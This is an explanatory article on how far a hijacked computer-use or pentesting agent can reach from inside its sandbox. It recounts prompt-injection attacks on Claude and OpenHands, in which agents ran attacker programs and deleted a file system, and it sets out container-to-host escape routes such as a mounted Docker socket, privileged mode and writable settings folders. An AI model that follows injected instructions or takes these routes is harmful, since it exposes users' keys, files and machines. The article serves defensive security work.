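# Blast radius of a hijacked computer-use agent in a sandbox

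## What a sandbox is meant to limit when an agent is hijacked

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer by reading the screen and issuing clicks, keystrokes and often shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). People use these agents for tasks such as booking a trip, filling in a supplier's form or copying figures between applications. Much of what the agent reads during these tasks comes from strangers, and some of it may contain a prompt injection. A prompt injection is a set of instructions that an attacker hides in content the agent reads, and that the agent follows as if they came from its user. An agent is hijacked when it carries out an attacker's instructions instead of its user's.

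Vendors advise running these agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to limit what the software inside it can reach. A sandbox does little to prevent hijacking, but it helps determine the blast radius, which is everything an attacker can read, change or act on after taking over the agent, such as the user's files, accounts and machines.

### The agent loop, and how text takes it over

The model acts on the computer only through the developer's program. *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's documentation for developers building on its Claude models, describes a cycle called the "agent loop". The program sends the model the user's request and a list of available actions. The model replies with one or more actions, such as taking a screenshot, clicking at specific coordinates or typing text. The program carries them out inside a container or virtual machine and returns the results, usually with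 a new screenshot. The model uses these to choose its next action, and the cycle repeats without input from the user until the model replies in plain text. Developers typically add a shell so that the model can also run commands.

The model runs on the provider's servers, so a sandbox around the desktop confines only the model's actions. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* points out that whatever the agent reads goes to the provider with or without a sandbox.

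An agent can be hijacked because the model receives the user's request and the screenshot together and decides what to do from all the text in both. Training makes the model tend to favor the user's words over a web page's, but no mechanism enforces that preference. Anthropic warns developers that Claude will in some circumstances follow commands in web pages or images even when they conflict with the user's instructions. For an agent that browses, Anthropic counts every page, embedded document, advertisement and dynamically loaded script as a possible source of such commands.

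Anthropic trains its models to resist injected instructions and runs classifiers (smaller programs that sort content into safe and suspicious) over the screenshots. When a classifier flags a screenshot, it steers the model to check whether the instruction came from the user. That check works poorly when no human is watching, and Anthropic tells developers to keep the other precautions in place.

### Which flaw leads from the sandbox to the host

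An attacker who hijacks an agent with a shell can run programs inside the sandbox. The common kinds of sandbox differ in which flaw the attacker must then find to get from the inside (the guest) to the computer that runs the sandbox (the host). This depends mostly on the kernel, the core of an operating system. Programs must make requests to the kernel, known as system calls, to open a file or send data.

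| Sandbox | What stands between agent and host | Flaw the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Operating-system rules about which files and addresses a process may use | A bug in the host's kernel, or a gap in the rules |
| Container | A separate view of files, processes and network, on the host's own kernel | A bug in the host's kernel, or a setting that grants too much |
| gVisor container | A program that intercepts system calls and answers most of them itself | A bug in gVisor, and then a way onward through the little kernel access that remains |
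| Virtual machine (VM) | A separate kernel on simulated hardware, which a hypervisor provides | A bug in the hypervisor or in the code that imitates hardware devices |
| Micro-VM | The same, with most of the imitation devices removed | The same kind of bug, in much less code |
| Cloud desktop | The provider's own isolation, often a VM, on the provider's hardware | A bug in that isolation, which leads to the provider's host and not to the user's computer |

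Process sandboxes and containers start quickly and use few resources because they share the host's kernel, but this also means a single kernel bug can let a program escape. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* rates the isolation strength of containers as "setup dependent". A hardened container runs the agent as an ordinary user, removes administrative powers, makes the system files read-only and blocks some system calls. Docker, a widely used container system, blocks about 44 system calls by default.

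gVisor buys its extra layer with speed. Pure calculation runs about as fast as before, but work that opens and closes many files can run 10 to 200 times slower. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, a group that studies attacks on AI systems, prefers gVisor to a fully shared kernel but considers its guarantees potentially weaker than those of full virtualization, in NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. Anthropic is more guarded about the ranking: a VM is not automatically safer than gVisor, since much depends on the hypervisor and its device code. Firecracker, a micro-VM system, cuts that code down and still starts a machine in under 125 milliseconds.

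These flaws are all hard to find, and an attacker often doesn't need them. Many agent products apply the sandbox only to shell commands, so helper programs that start automatically, such as hooks (scripts that run when a given event occurs), run on the host with the user's full rights. If the agent can write to the file that configures a hook, the attacker's code runs outside the sandbox the next time the hook fires. NVIDIA's mandatory controls therefore include blocking writes to such files and blocking network connections to unapproved sites, while it only recommends a separate kernel. That order seems right for this threat, because even a perfect hypervisor lets through whatever the owner has allowed.

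### Likelihood and damage

*How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic's engineering account of its own agents, divides the risk of a deployment into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Anthropic writes that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, but that the possible damage grows as agents gain abilities and access. A sandbox limits what an agent can do even if the model has been misled, whereas defences inside the model influence what the agent tends to do.

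The best-known figures for how likely a hijack is come from the security firm Gray Swan, whose Agent Red Teaming benchmark measures how often prompt injections succeed. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeed in roughly 0.1% of single attempts and around 5–6% of the time within 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts the text after each failure. This is an improvement over Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt and 63% of the time within 100.

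Later figures are not comparable with these because they come from a different benchmark. TechFeed, a secondary source, reports that Anthropic retired the old one because its models had nearly saturated it, and moved to one with 28 scenarios across coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. On the new benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to the system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Within 15 attempts, the rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every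 prompt-injection test, but it also reports that the new model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

An average across several kinds of agent understates how often attacks succeed against agents that operate a graphical desktop. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives attacks a success rate of zero over 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. On a graphical desktop, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards, and by the 200th attempt the figure was 57.1% even with them. Newer models do far better overall, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that most of Claude Haiku 5.5's remaining weakness on a Gray Swan benchmark was still in graphical computer use. Nearly all of these numbers are Anthropic's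 own. When VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers, it found a published test of computer use only in Anthropic's.

Even a 0.1% chance of hijacking per attempt leaves damage to limit. If a firm runs 1,000 agents and each meets one hostile text a day comparable to those in the benchmark, the firm should expect about one hijacked agent every day. For a single agent, the chance of at least one hijacking in a year is 1 − 0.999^365, or about 31%, if the attempts are independent. They are probably not fully independent, because the same formula gives 9.5% for 100 attempts, where Anthropic measured 5–6%. The agent may resist every attempt in some test scenarios, though the rounding of "roughly 0.1%" could account for part of the gap.

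An ordinary user's odds are much better than this because most web pages carry no attack. But the odds favor an attacker who has chosen a target, because rewriting a sentence on a web page takes almost no effort.

Expected loss is the likelihood of a hijack times the damage it does. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the single-attempt hijack rate fell from 0.5% to 0.2%. If the owner responds by giving the agent access to assets worth three times as much, the expected loss rises by a fifth (0.2 × 3 = 0.6, against 0.5).

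### Anthropic's four precautions

Anthropic's current documentation for computer use recommends running the agent in a dedicated VM or container with minimal privileges, giving it no access to sensitive data such as login details, limiting its internet access to an allowlist of domains, and having a human confirm consequential decisions. Each measure limits a different part of the blast radius.

The VM or container protects the host, but not what the owner puts inside it. If a browser in the sandbox is logged in to an account, the sandbox already contains a secret, because the browser holds a session cookie, a token that lets anyone who has it act as the user.

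Keeping sensitive data out of the sandbox limits what a hijacked agent can steal. If the agent must use an account, Anthropic's deployment guide suggests a credential proxy, a program outside the sandbox that adds the secret to outgoing requests so that the agent never holds it. An attacker can still send requests through the proxy while the agent is hijacked, but cannot steal the key for later use. Files need the same care, because even a read-only copy of a code folder can contain database passwords, cloud keys and private keys.

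The allowlist reduces exposure to malicious content, which is Anthropic's stated reason for it, because the agent can reach fewer hostile pages. It also limits egress, the network traffic leaving the sandbox, so an attacker has fewer places to send stolen data. The attacker can still send data to any site on the list. If a proxy checks the name of the destination without decrypting the traffic, an attacker can also disguise where a connection really goes.

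Human confirmation limits the purchases, payments and agreements a hijacked agent can make. The check has to come before each action, because the model can return several actions at once and complete a multistep operation within one turn of the loop. It also depends on a person reading the requests, and people who see many of them tend to stop reading them.

### An invented case and five questions

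Suppose a small firm uses an agent to book business travel. The agent runs in a VM on a rented cloud server. Its browser is logged in to the office manager's mailbox, because airlines and hotels send confirmations there. The server has a cloud role (a set of permissions the provider attaches to a machine) so that the agent can save receipts to the firm's online storage. A folder on the server, which staff also open from their own desks, is mounted (made visible) inside the VM with write access. Network access is open, since nobody can list every hotel's website in advance. Then a hotel's page carries a prompt injection, and the agent follows it. What the attacker can reach depends on the answers to five questions.

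1. What secrets were inside? The mailbox's session cookie was, and so in effect were the credentials of the cloud role, which the VM can request from the metadata endpoint, an address reachable only from inside a cloud machine. The mounted folder adds passport scans and a saved card number. The mailbox is worth more than its contents, because many other services send their password-reset links to it.

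2. Where could it connect? Anywhere on the internet. The attacker can copy the folder and the mail to a server of their own, have the VM take further orders from that server, and write to the firm's customers from a genuine address. Depending on how the firm set up the VM's network, other machines in the same network may be within reach as well.

3. What did it share with the host? One folder. The attacker can alter or delete what is in it and leave a document there for an employee to open on an office computer, which gets past the VM without any flaw in the hypervisor.

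4. What survived a reset? Rebuilding the VM removes whatever the attacker installed in it, and NVIDIA advises rebuilding on a schedule, for instance weekly, because old sandboxes pile up credentials and files from earlier work. The rebuild does not touch the mounted folder, where a second injection may be waiting for the next session. Nor does it recall the stolen mail, undo changes in the cloud storage or cancel a copied cookie, which works until it expires or the mail provider ends the session.

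5. What did the isolation protect? The server's operating system, the rest of its disk and any other VMs on it. That is worth having, and in this case it is also the part of the firm that mattered least to the attacker.

The firm had followed Anthropic's advice about the VM but none of the rest. A separate mailbox that received only travel confirmations would have removed the largest item from the list, though it would have caused the office manager some inconvenience. Without a cloud role on the server, the agent could not have reached the firm's online storage, and it could have saved receipts to the folder instead. A read-only mount would have prevented the planted document but not the theft of the passport scans. An allowlist of a few booking sites would have kept the agent off the hotel's own page, but it could still have sent data out through the mailbox. Requiring confirmation before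 each payment would have stopped a fraudulent booking, but the agent could still have read the mail without anyone's approval.

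## Anthropic's demonstration container, October 2024

Anthropic released computer use to developers on 22 October 2024. It did not host a computer for the model to operate, so it published a demonstration that set one up on the developer's machine. A single command started a Docker container with Ubuntu Linux, a desktop, a browser and a server for viewing the screen remotely. The developer Simon Willison ran the command on a Mac that day and published it in full in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* (2024). The command is good evidence of what a hijacked agent could have reached, because people trying a demonstration probably rarely change its settings.

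### One sentence on a web page

Within days, the security researcher Johann Rehberger hijacked the agent. As he describes in *ZombAIs*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, he first set up a command-and-control server, which an attacker uses to send commands to compromised machines. He then prepared a Linux program that would connect to the server and put the program on a website.

His early web pages told Claude to fetch the program with a shell command, and Claude balked at the untrusted address. So he replaced the instructions with one sentence asking the computer to download a "support tool" from a link and launch it. This time Claude downloaded the file by clicking the link in Firefox. When it could not find the file, it searched for it with the shell, made it executable and ran it.

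The program connected to Rehberger's server and gave him a remote shell on the agent's machine. He used it to find his program in the downloads folder, and the demonstration ended there. He does not report using the API key, changing a shared folder or contacting other machines on the local network, and he does not list the settings he used. He calls the target only the "Claude Computer Use host"; Willison (2024) identified it as Anthropic's demo on 25 October. Any estimate of what he could have done with the shell therefore has to assume that he kept the demo's standard settings.

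### What the launch command put within reach

The command shows most of those settings but not what the agent could do inside the container. Willison had Claude install a missing video program, so the agent could add system software. Two days after the release, Jason Martin (2024) of the security firm HiddenLayer described an attack in *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use*. He hid a destructive instruction in a PDF and asked Claude to set up some software by following the document. Claude recognised the instruction as dangerous and stopped. Martin then disguised it and added a claim that the machine was for security testing, and Claude deleted the container's entire file system. Deleting the file system takes administrator rights, so a hijacked agent had them inside the container.

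| Setting on 22 October 2024 | What it offered an attacker | What the tests showed |
|---|---|---|
| Docker passed the user's Anthropic API key into the container | Use of Claude at the user's expense | Rehberger did not try it |
| Docker mounted a settings folder from the user's home directory, with write access | Lasting changes to files on the host | Rehberger did not try it |
| The command set no limit on outgoing connections | Any server on the internet, and probably the local network | Rehberger's program reached his server; he did not try the local network |
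| The command published four ports (numbered channels for network connections) | A way into the desktop and the chat from outside the container | Willison opened both in a browser on his Mac |
| The agent had administrator rights inside the container | Control over the files and software in it | Willison had Claude install software; Martin had it delete everything |

The API key was the only valuable secret in a freshly started container. The program that drives the agent loop needs the key to send requests to the model, and Anthropic put that program in the same container as the desktop. Docker supplied the key as an environment variable, a named value that programs launched from a shell normally inherit, so Rehberger's program may well have had the key as soon as it started. An attacker who copied the key could have used Claude on the owner's account until the owner cancelled the key or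 reached a spending limit. If the loop had run outside the container and passed in only clicks and keystrokes, the key would never have entered the container.

The browser started without any logins, but the user could sign in to accounts from it. *Exploiting Computer Control Agents (CCAs)*, a red-teaming report on Anthropic's computer use that is dated 2024 but cites a paper from 2025, includes a scenario in which the user is logged in to Google. The user asks the agent to install a browser extension, and a planted answer on a programming forum lists copying the user's Google session cookie to another website as an installation step. Deleting the container afterwards would not end the attacker's access to the account.

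Rehberger's remote shell showed that the container allowed outgoing connections. The container could probably also reach the local network, though this is an inference from Docker's defaults. Docker by default sends a container's outgoing traffic through the host's connection, so a device that responds to the host will usually respond to the container too. In a home, an attacker might reach the router's settings page, and in an office, a file server open to any computer in the building. How much an attacker could have done there depends on the network, and neither Rehberger nor Martin examined this.

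The published ports let connections into the container. One served a page that combined the chat with a view of the desktop, and another served the chat alone. The remaining two gave access to the desktop, one in a browser and the other through a remote-viewing program. Docker by default opens published ports on all of the host's network connections, and the command did not change this. Unless a firewall or password stopped them, other people on the same office or café network could have opened the chat and given the agent orders without a prompt injection. A small change to the command would have limited the ports to the host itself.

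The container also shared a kernel and a folder with its host. On a Mac, as boxd's *Give a computer use agent a real desktop* notes, the kernel belongs to a Linux virtual machine that Docker runs in the background, so an escape from the container would reach that machine first. boxd, which sells hosted machines for agents, considers the shared kernel a smaller risk than what users mount into the container and log in to from it. That fits this case, though escapes from containers on Linux have sometimes given attackers control of the host. The demonstration mounted only the folder that held its own settings. A user who wanted the agent to work on real documents would have had to mount those too, giving the agent the same write access to them.

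In Martin's test, Claude deleted every file it could reach, but the isolation kept the user's operating system, documents and everyday browser out of reach. With the standard settings, the damage would probably have extended to one folder on the host, the mounted settings folder, because a command that deletes everything in a container normally deletes the contents of mounted folders too.

### What a restart removed

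A user who started a new container from Anthropic's image got a clean desktop without the attacker's program. Restarting the old container would have left Rehberger's program in the downloads folder, because Docker keeps a stopped container's files until someone deletes the container, and the launch command did not tell Docker to delete it on exit.

The settings folder was stored on the host, so it remained after each container was gone. Glama (2024), a walkthrough published on the day of the release, gives the same command with the same folder mounted, so people who followed it also had this link to the host. An attacker who could write to the folder could make changes that carried over to later sessions, and the harm would depend on what the demonstration read back from it. If the settings included standing instructions for the model, an attacker could have altered them to steer the next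 session before the agent opened any pages.

An attacker could have done the same more easily by leaving a second injection in a mounted folder of documents. The CCAs report found that the agent was easily persuaded by instructions in local files, and suggested that it might be warier of web pages because attacks usually arrive that way. It also found that injections worked better when they resembled the user's task. An attacker with a remote shell can read the user's files and write an injection to match that task.

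Restarting the container does not cancel a stolen key. The owner has to notice the theft and then revoke the key. Nothing in the standard container was designed to alert the owner, and Claude's own account of its work might not have done so either, because Claude had treated the download as a support tool and launched it as the page asked.

### Later versions

The launch command specified the "latest" version of the image, whose contents could change without any change to the command. Docker does not check for a newer version if it already has a copy, so someone who first ran the demonstration in October 2024 could still have been running the October version much later.

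By March 2025, when the documentation covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had added classifiers that make Claude ask the user about suspicious screenshots. These classifiers and the better resistance of newer models make a hijack like Rehberger's less likely, but a key in the container is still exposed if a hijack succeeds. The same documentation told developers to use a VM or container "with minimal privileges", but the demonstration's agent could install packages and delete system files. A developer who copied the quick start and skipped the warnings got a less secure set-up than the one Anthropic advised.

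Moving the container off the user's computer solves part of the problem. Modal, a company that runs sandboxes on its own servers, has a guide to running the same Anthropic image there. A hijacked agent then has no route to the user's home network, and if it escapes the container, it reaches Modal's equipment instead of the user's computer. But the guide's setup still puts the API key in the sandbox, where the agent loop needs it, and exposes the ports for the chat and the desktop.

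### The same attack on a coding agent

In 2025 Rehberger repeated the attack on OpenHands (formerly OpenDevin), an agent that writes and runs software. He reused his web page and changed only the program it offered. He asked the agent only to load a website. Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands* reports that the agent downloaded and ran the program, and that his server received another connection. A second attack also worked on the first attempt. It used the kind of page that tricks people into pasting commands into a terminal, and OpenHands pasted them.

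Rehberger advises people who run OpenHands on their own computers to follow the vendor's instructions for using a sandbox. An exploit can then take only what is in the container, which he calls "still not great" because the code, data and secrets there remain exposed. He does not say what his own test container held, so it is unconfirmed that it was more valuable to an attacker than the standard Anthropic container, which held one key and a few settings. In ordinary use, an OpenHands container very probably would be more valuable, because a coding agent has little to do without source code and often needs a token to fetch that code and send back changes. An attacker with write access to a repository could alter software that other people install.

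Rehberger concludes in his post that the attack can lead to "full system compromise", including the API keys on the host. That is right for a user who skipped the sandbox, but for one who followed the instructions, the compromised system is the container, and his own advice depends on that difference.

He also points out a leak that a container does not stop. If an agent's reply includes an image stored on an attacker's server, the user's own computer fetches the image to display it, and the image's address can contain stolen text. This traffic never passes through the container's network, so the container's firewall would miss it. He still recommends limiting the container's outgoing connections, which would have blocked the connection to his server.

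Rehberger reported the problem to All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands, on 13 March 2025. The company acknowledged it on 30 March after he followed up. His timeline lists no reply to two more inquiries in June and July, and he published on 10 August. The post does not report a fix.

### Whether the machine was disposable

Rehberger arguably gained very little in October 2024. A container takes a minute to replace, and an attacker who controls it has a desktop with no files of interest and a browser with no history. Willison's first session was nearly as low in risk. He had Claude search his website, compile two small C programs and try a Sudoku, which it failed to solve, and he could have thrown all of it away.

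The reply is correct if the container holds no secrets, shares no writable folder with the host, can contact only a few destinations and disappears after each task. The standard settings met none of these conditions. Passing in the API key did the most certain damage, because every user had to do it and a thief could keep using the key after the container was gone. The writable settings folder was a lesser concern, since its value to an attacker depended on what later sessions read from it. The open network made both problems worse by letting an attacker control the machine live and copy data out of it. It also let an attacker use an otherwise empty machine to attack other people.

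Someone trying the demonstration alone for an afternoon was still likely to lose only a little money, up to any spending limit on the account. A developer who passed in a key already used by a product could lose much more, because the thief would be spending the product's budget and cancelling the key would interrupt the product until the developer replaced it. Creating a separate key with a low limit and revoking it afterwards would have taken almost no effort and made the disposable-machine argument nearly true. Leaving out the shared folder would have been nearly as easy, since the user would only have had to re-enter the settings each time.

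Closing the network would have limited the demonstration more, because it existed to show an agent using the ordinary web. The red-teaming report on computer use describes attacks that began with an advertisement, a forum comment and a pop-up, and two of them, like Rehberger's, ended in remote control of the machine. An allowlist would have kept the agent away from most such pages. The report's tests took place in a development environment, and it warns that real deployments may hold sensitive information. A user who was pleased with the demonstration had good reason to add such information by logging in to a mailbox or mounting a folder of work. Each such step made the container less disposable, while the launch command stayed the same.

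## Containers that exposed their host: a 2026 study of penetration-testing agents

Rehberger and Martin both hijacked the agent in Anthropic's demonstration container, but neither tried to get from the container to the host. Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues tried this with a different kind of agent. Their study, *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (June 2026), covers 12 popular open-source agents for penetration testing, the practice of attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

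These agents type shell commands instead of clicking on a desktop, but they work in a similar loop. A program called the orchestrator runs the loop and holds the keys. The worker, usually a Docker container with security tools, carries out the commands. Nine of the 12 agents can use such a container, and the other three (METATRON, nebula and xalgorix) have no sandbox.

The researchers kept each agent's default settings but switched on every optional protection. They also assumed that users had changed the default passwords and wiped the worker after each job, so a careless user would be at greater risk than the results suggest. All four researchers work for Cracken, which sells such security tools and gains if its rivals look weak, but they list the exact version of each agent they tested so others can check the findings.

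### How the researchers hijacked the agents

The attacker in the study controls only the system that the user told the agent to test. The researchers set up such systems as honeypots, machines meant to lure intruders. On one, a web folder held an encrypted password file, the program that opens it, and a log in which someone had apparently leaked the master password. An agent looking for weaknesses has good reason to download all three and try the password.

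The program did decrypt the file, but the researchers had also written a bug into it, of a kind that honest developers make by accident. The password file triggered the bug and ran the attacker's command. Agents that inspected the program first found nothing malicious, because the harmful part was in the data. A filter for hidden instructions would miss this attack, which was not a prompt injection because nothing in the honeypot told the agent what to do. The attacker could still run programs inside the sandbox, as Rehberger could when Claude launched his "support tool".

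To measure how often the trick works, the researchers rebuilt ten of the agents in a common test framework, using the original prompts and tools. They ran each agent with each of six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, against each of three honeypots. The attacker's command ran in 176 of 180 attempts, or 97.8%. In the other four, the model refused to start the penetration test.

That rate probably does not apply to an agent that books travel, because a penetration-testing agent is instructed to find leaked passwords and use them, and the trap was designed around those instructions.

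### How many agents led to the host

Pasquini and colleagues report that they gained some access to the host through 10 of the 12 agents, and could run any program there through eight. Three of those eight had no sandbox, so hijacking the agent was enough to put the attacker on the host. The other five were full escapes, out of nine agents that ran in a container.

| Agent | What let the attacker out | What the attacker got |
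|---|---|---|
| DarkMoon, PentAGI | Docker's control socket inside a container | Full control of the host |
| CAI | A container in "privileged" mode | Full control of the host |
| AIRecon | The host's network, and a host program that took orders without a password | Any program on the host, run by the agent's own software |
| PentestAgent | The agent's settings folder, mounted with write access | Any program on the host, with the user's rights, at the next start |
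| RedAmon | A service that took orders without a password | The host's network, but not its files |
| PentestGPT | No route to the host described | Unconfirmed |
| STRIX, Artemis | Nothing reliable | No access to the host |

The researchers label RedAmon's result "partial", and it counts towards the 10 but not the eight. PentestGPT is harder to classify. The study's summary table lists the attacker as having run programs on PentestGPT's host, but the appendix on escape routes leaves PentestGPT out, and the attack the researchers describe in detail reaches only the orchestrator, which runs inside the container. The total of eight is also correct only if PentestGPT is excluded, so five of nine is the safer figure.

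The attacker could reach more than the host. The researchers accessed keys or records of earlier work in 11 of the 12 agents, and in RedAmon these records included every user's past sessions. Seven agents had guardrails, such as RedAmon's list of about 150 sensitive domains that were off-limits to the agent. But the guardrails checked the commands that the model proposed, so an attacker with a shell on the worker could bypass them by running commands directly. In all 12 cases, the attacker could use the worker to attack other people.

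### Why no kernel flaw was needed

In all five full escapes, the attacker used access that the agent's own configuration provided. None of the escapes depended on a bug in the kernel that the container shares with its host.

Docker's daemon, a background program with administrator rights on the host, accepts commands through a socket, a local channel that appears as a file. Some developers mount this file inside a container so that the software there can start other containers. According to AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026), a post about a sandbox for AI agents, anyone who can use the socket has administrator rights on the host, because Docker can share any host folder with a new container. An attacker can therefore start a container that includes the host's whole disk. The kernel still enforces the new container's limits correctly, but the host's files are now inside them. DarkMoon mounted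 the socket in the container where the agent runs its commands. PentAGI's example settings file turned the socket on, so this escape was available to attackers in every installation that followed the quick-start guide.

CAI started its container in privileged mode, which gave it nearly every administrative power the kernel can grant and switched off Docker's usual system-call filters. An administrator inside such a container can open the host's disk directly. The researchers found four ways to do this, each with a single command. The kernel allowed all four because CAI's settings permitted them.

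**The host's network.** A container normally has its own network, so a program inside it that connects to "this computer" reaches the container, not the host. AIRecon's container shared the host's network, so its programs could reach services that accept connections only from the host itself. One of these was AIRecon's orchestrator, which ran on the host and required no password. The attacker could send it messages that looked like the user's own, which the model had no reason to distrust, and one of the agent's tools ran code on the host instead of in the container.

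PentestAgent mounted its settings folder from the user's home directory into the container with write access. The settings include a list of helper programs that PentestAgent starts on the host. If an attacker adds a program to that list, it runs with the user's rights the next time the user starts the agent, and it receives the API keys that PentestAgent holds.

**Local services without passwords.** RedAmon kept its orchestrator and worker in separate containers but put both on one network. Its scanning service accepted commands from anything on that network, and those commands could specify which container image to launch. The attacker could make it launch their own image with access to the host's network.

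On a Windows PC or a Mac, "host" can mean either Docker's Linux virtual machine or the computer itself. The virtual machine stands between the container and the computer but offers limited protection. In *Cracking the Isolation*, Gamazo Sanchez and Surana describe several ways to get from the virtual machine to Windows and conclude that the boundary "is not a hardened security layer".

### Three routes to the host

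The escapes are easier to compare if one asks what would have closed each of them.

A flaw in the isolation software needs a patch from the vendor. In early 2024, Docker fixed a bug in runc, the component that starts containers, that could give a process in a new container access to the host's files. In August 2025, it fixed a bug in Docker Desktop that let a malicious container send commands to Docker even when the socket wasn't mounted. DarkMoon's users had granted the same access through configuration. No escape in the study used such a bug, although Pasquini and colleagues note that every extra privilege makes these bugs easier to exploit.

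Running a container in privileged mode or giving it the Docker socket provides access to the host by design, so there is no bug to patch. The owner can remove that access by changing the configuration, but this often means losing a feature.

The third route is a helper program outside the sandbox that obeys requests from inside. Examples are AIRecon's orchestrator, RedAmon's scanning service and PentestAgent's host program, which took its requests as a settings file. A setting made each helper reachable, but the damage came from its failure to check who sent the requests. The Docker daemon is also a helper in this sense, but it makes more sense to count its socket as a setting, because the daemon cannot distinguish a trusted user from an attacker once both have the socket.

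### Two reported escapes from Docker Sandboxes

A micro-VM closes some of these routes. Docker's *Isolation layers* explains that Docker Sandboxes, a product for running coding agents, gives each agent its own kernel, so administrator rights inside the micro-VM give no direct power over the host. Each micro-VM also has its own copy of Docker, with "no path back to the host" according to Docker's *Why MicroVMs*. Docker's *Security model* makes the narrower claim that the agent can reach only what the user explicitly shares from the host. Sharing requires programs on the host that handle requests from inside the micro-VM.

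Two flaws reported on 15 September 2026 concern such programs. Both are unconfirmed because the details come from *Docker Sandboxes* on stack.watch, a site that collects vulnerability notices, and not from Docker or the people who found the flaws.

CVE-2026-77179, with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, affects Macs. A server on the host gives the micro-VM access to the user's project folder. Software inside the micro-VM could make this server follow a link out of the folder, then read or change other files on the host. That access could be enough to run programs on the host.

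CVE-2026-79994, which scores 8.7, is in a relay that connects programs in the micro-VM to sockets in the shared folder. The relay checked that a socket was inside the folder before connecting to it. An attacker could redirect the path after the check, so that the host connected to a different socket. If the new path led to the host's own Docker socket, the attacker would be in much the same position as one who had hijacked DarkMoon.

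Both flaws went through a helper, as AIRecon's did, but they relied on a bug, whereas AIRecon had no check at all. Neither required breaking the hypervisor, though CVE-2026-77179 is a borderline case because a file-sharing server is part of the simulated hardware and could equally count as isolation software. The distinction matters less to the owner than the remedy, which is a patch in both cases. A sandbox with no shared folder should also be much less exposed to either flaw.

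Imperva's *CopyEscape* describes CVE-2026-17106, in which a malicious container waits for the user to copy files out of it and then writes outside the folder the user chose. Imperva adds that Docker confirmed the same flaw in the copy command of Docker Sandboxes. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a simpler flaw in Docker Sandboxes that left a host folder writable from inside the sandbox even though the user had shared it as read-only.

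The settings-folder problem also has a counterpart there, though again only stack.watch reports it. Up to version 0.50.0, an attacker who could change a shared project's settings for Git, the tool that tracks versions of code, could make Git on the host run a program the next time the user fetched changes. stack.watch also lists two October flaws in how the product protects credentials. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, also shares host folders with a virtual machine, so it raises similar questions.

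### How far the study applies to ordinary agents

Penetration-testing agents are an unfavourable sample. Some give their containers powers that Docker withholds by default, such as changing network settings or inspecting the memory of other programs, and the worker in every agent tested runs as an administrator. An agent that fills in a supplier's form needs only a browser, a screen and a keyboard. Anthropic's 2024 demonstration ran its container without the Docker socket, privileged mode or the host's network. It did mount a settings folder with write access, as PentestAgent does, but the program that drove the agent ran inside the container, so a planted setting would have taken effect there and not on the host.

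Still, three of the five full escapes had little to do with penetration testing. DarkMoon and PentAGI exposed the socket, and PentestAgent shared its settings. No port scanner needs either. Developers choose them for convenience and could easily make the same choice for an office agent. CAI's privileged mode and AIRecon's shared network are more closely tied to penetration testing, although Pasquini and colleagues also found containers with more privileges than their tools required.

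Pillar Security's *One Docker Socket to Rule Them All* describes escapes from the sandboxes of Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI, three widely used coding agents. The sandbox in question let programs read any file, including the Docker socket. On a Mac, a program could use the socket to have Docker start a container outside the sandbox's control, and through that container gain write access to the user's whole home directory. Many programmers keep Docker running all day, so the socket is often present even if nobody mounted it for the agent. The developer of AI-Jail, the sandbox that AkitaOnRails describes, has since switched Docker access off by default and warns users who turn it on.

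STRIX is the best evidence that a useful agent can stay contained. Its container had extra network powers and an address for reaching the host, yet the researchers found no way to escape, no keys to steal and no way to persist after a reset. This doesn't prove that none exist, but it suggests that extra powers are tolerable if the container holds no secrets and nothing on the host accepts commands from it.

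Pasquini and colleagues recommend a similar design for all such agents. The worker gets no keys and no shared folders, and it hands over files through one narrow channel that the orchestrator can inspect. Tools that need special powers run in their own small containers, which accept only a few fixed kinds of request. These containers make a penetration-testing agent more complex to build, although only a few of its tools need them. The owner of an ordinary computer-use agent can usually skip them and leave the extra powers out.

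## API keys inside and outside the machine: Devin and Docker Sandboxes

Pasquini and colleagues found no keys to steal in STRIX's container, but many agents cannot work without keys. A coding agent calls a model, downloads source code and sends back changes, and the services it uses usually require a secret, such as an API key. The owner can put the secret in the agent's machine, or keep it outside and have a credential proxy add it to the agent's requests. Devin, a coding agent that Cognition runs on cloud machines, can access secrets directly. Docker Sandboxes and Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents use a proxy.

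### Where a machine keeps its secrets

Anthropic's 2024 demonstration passed in its API key as an environment variable. Developers also keep keys in settings files next to their code, often named ".env". Command-line tools save logins in the user's home folder, and browsers keep session cookies there. Any program running as that user can normally read all of these.

Files with API keys are hard to hide from a coding agent that runs on the developer's own computer, as OpenAI's Codex can. *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that Codex's commands can by default read most of the files the developer can read. Compilers and build tools need libraries from all over the disk, so a stricter rule would break ordinary work, but settings files with API keys may remain readable as a result. To compensate, OpenAI turns off network access by default, so a hijacked command could read a key but would have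 no direct way to upload it.

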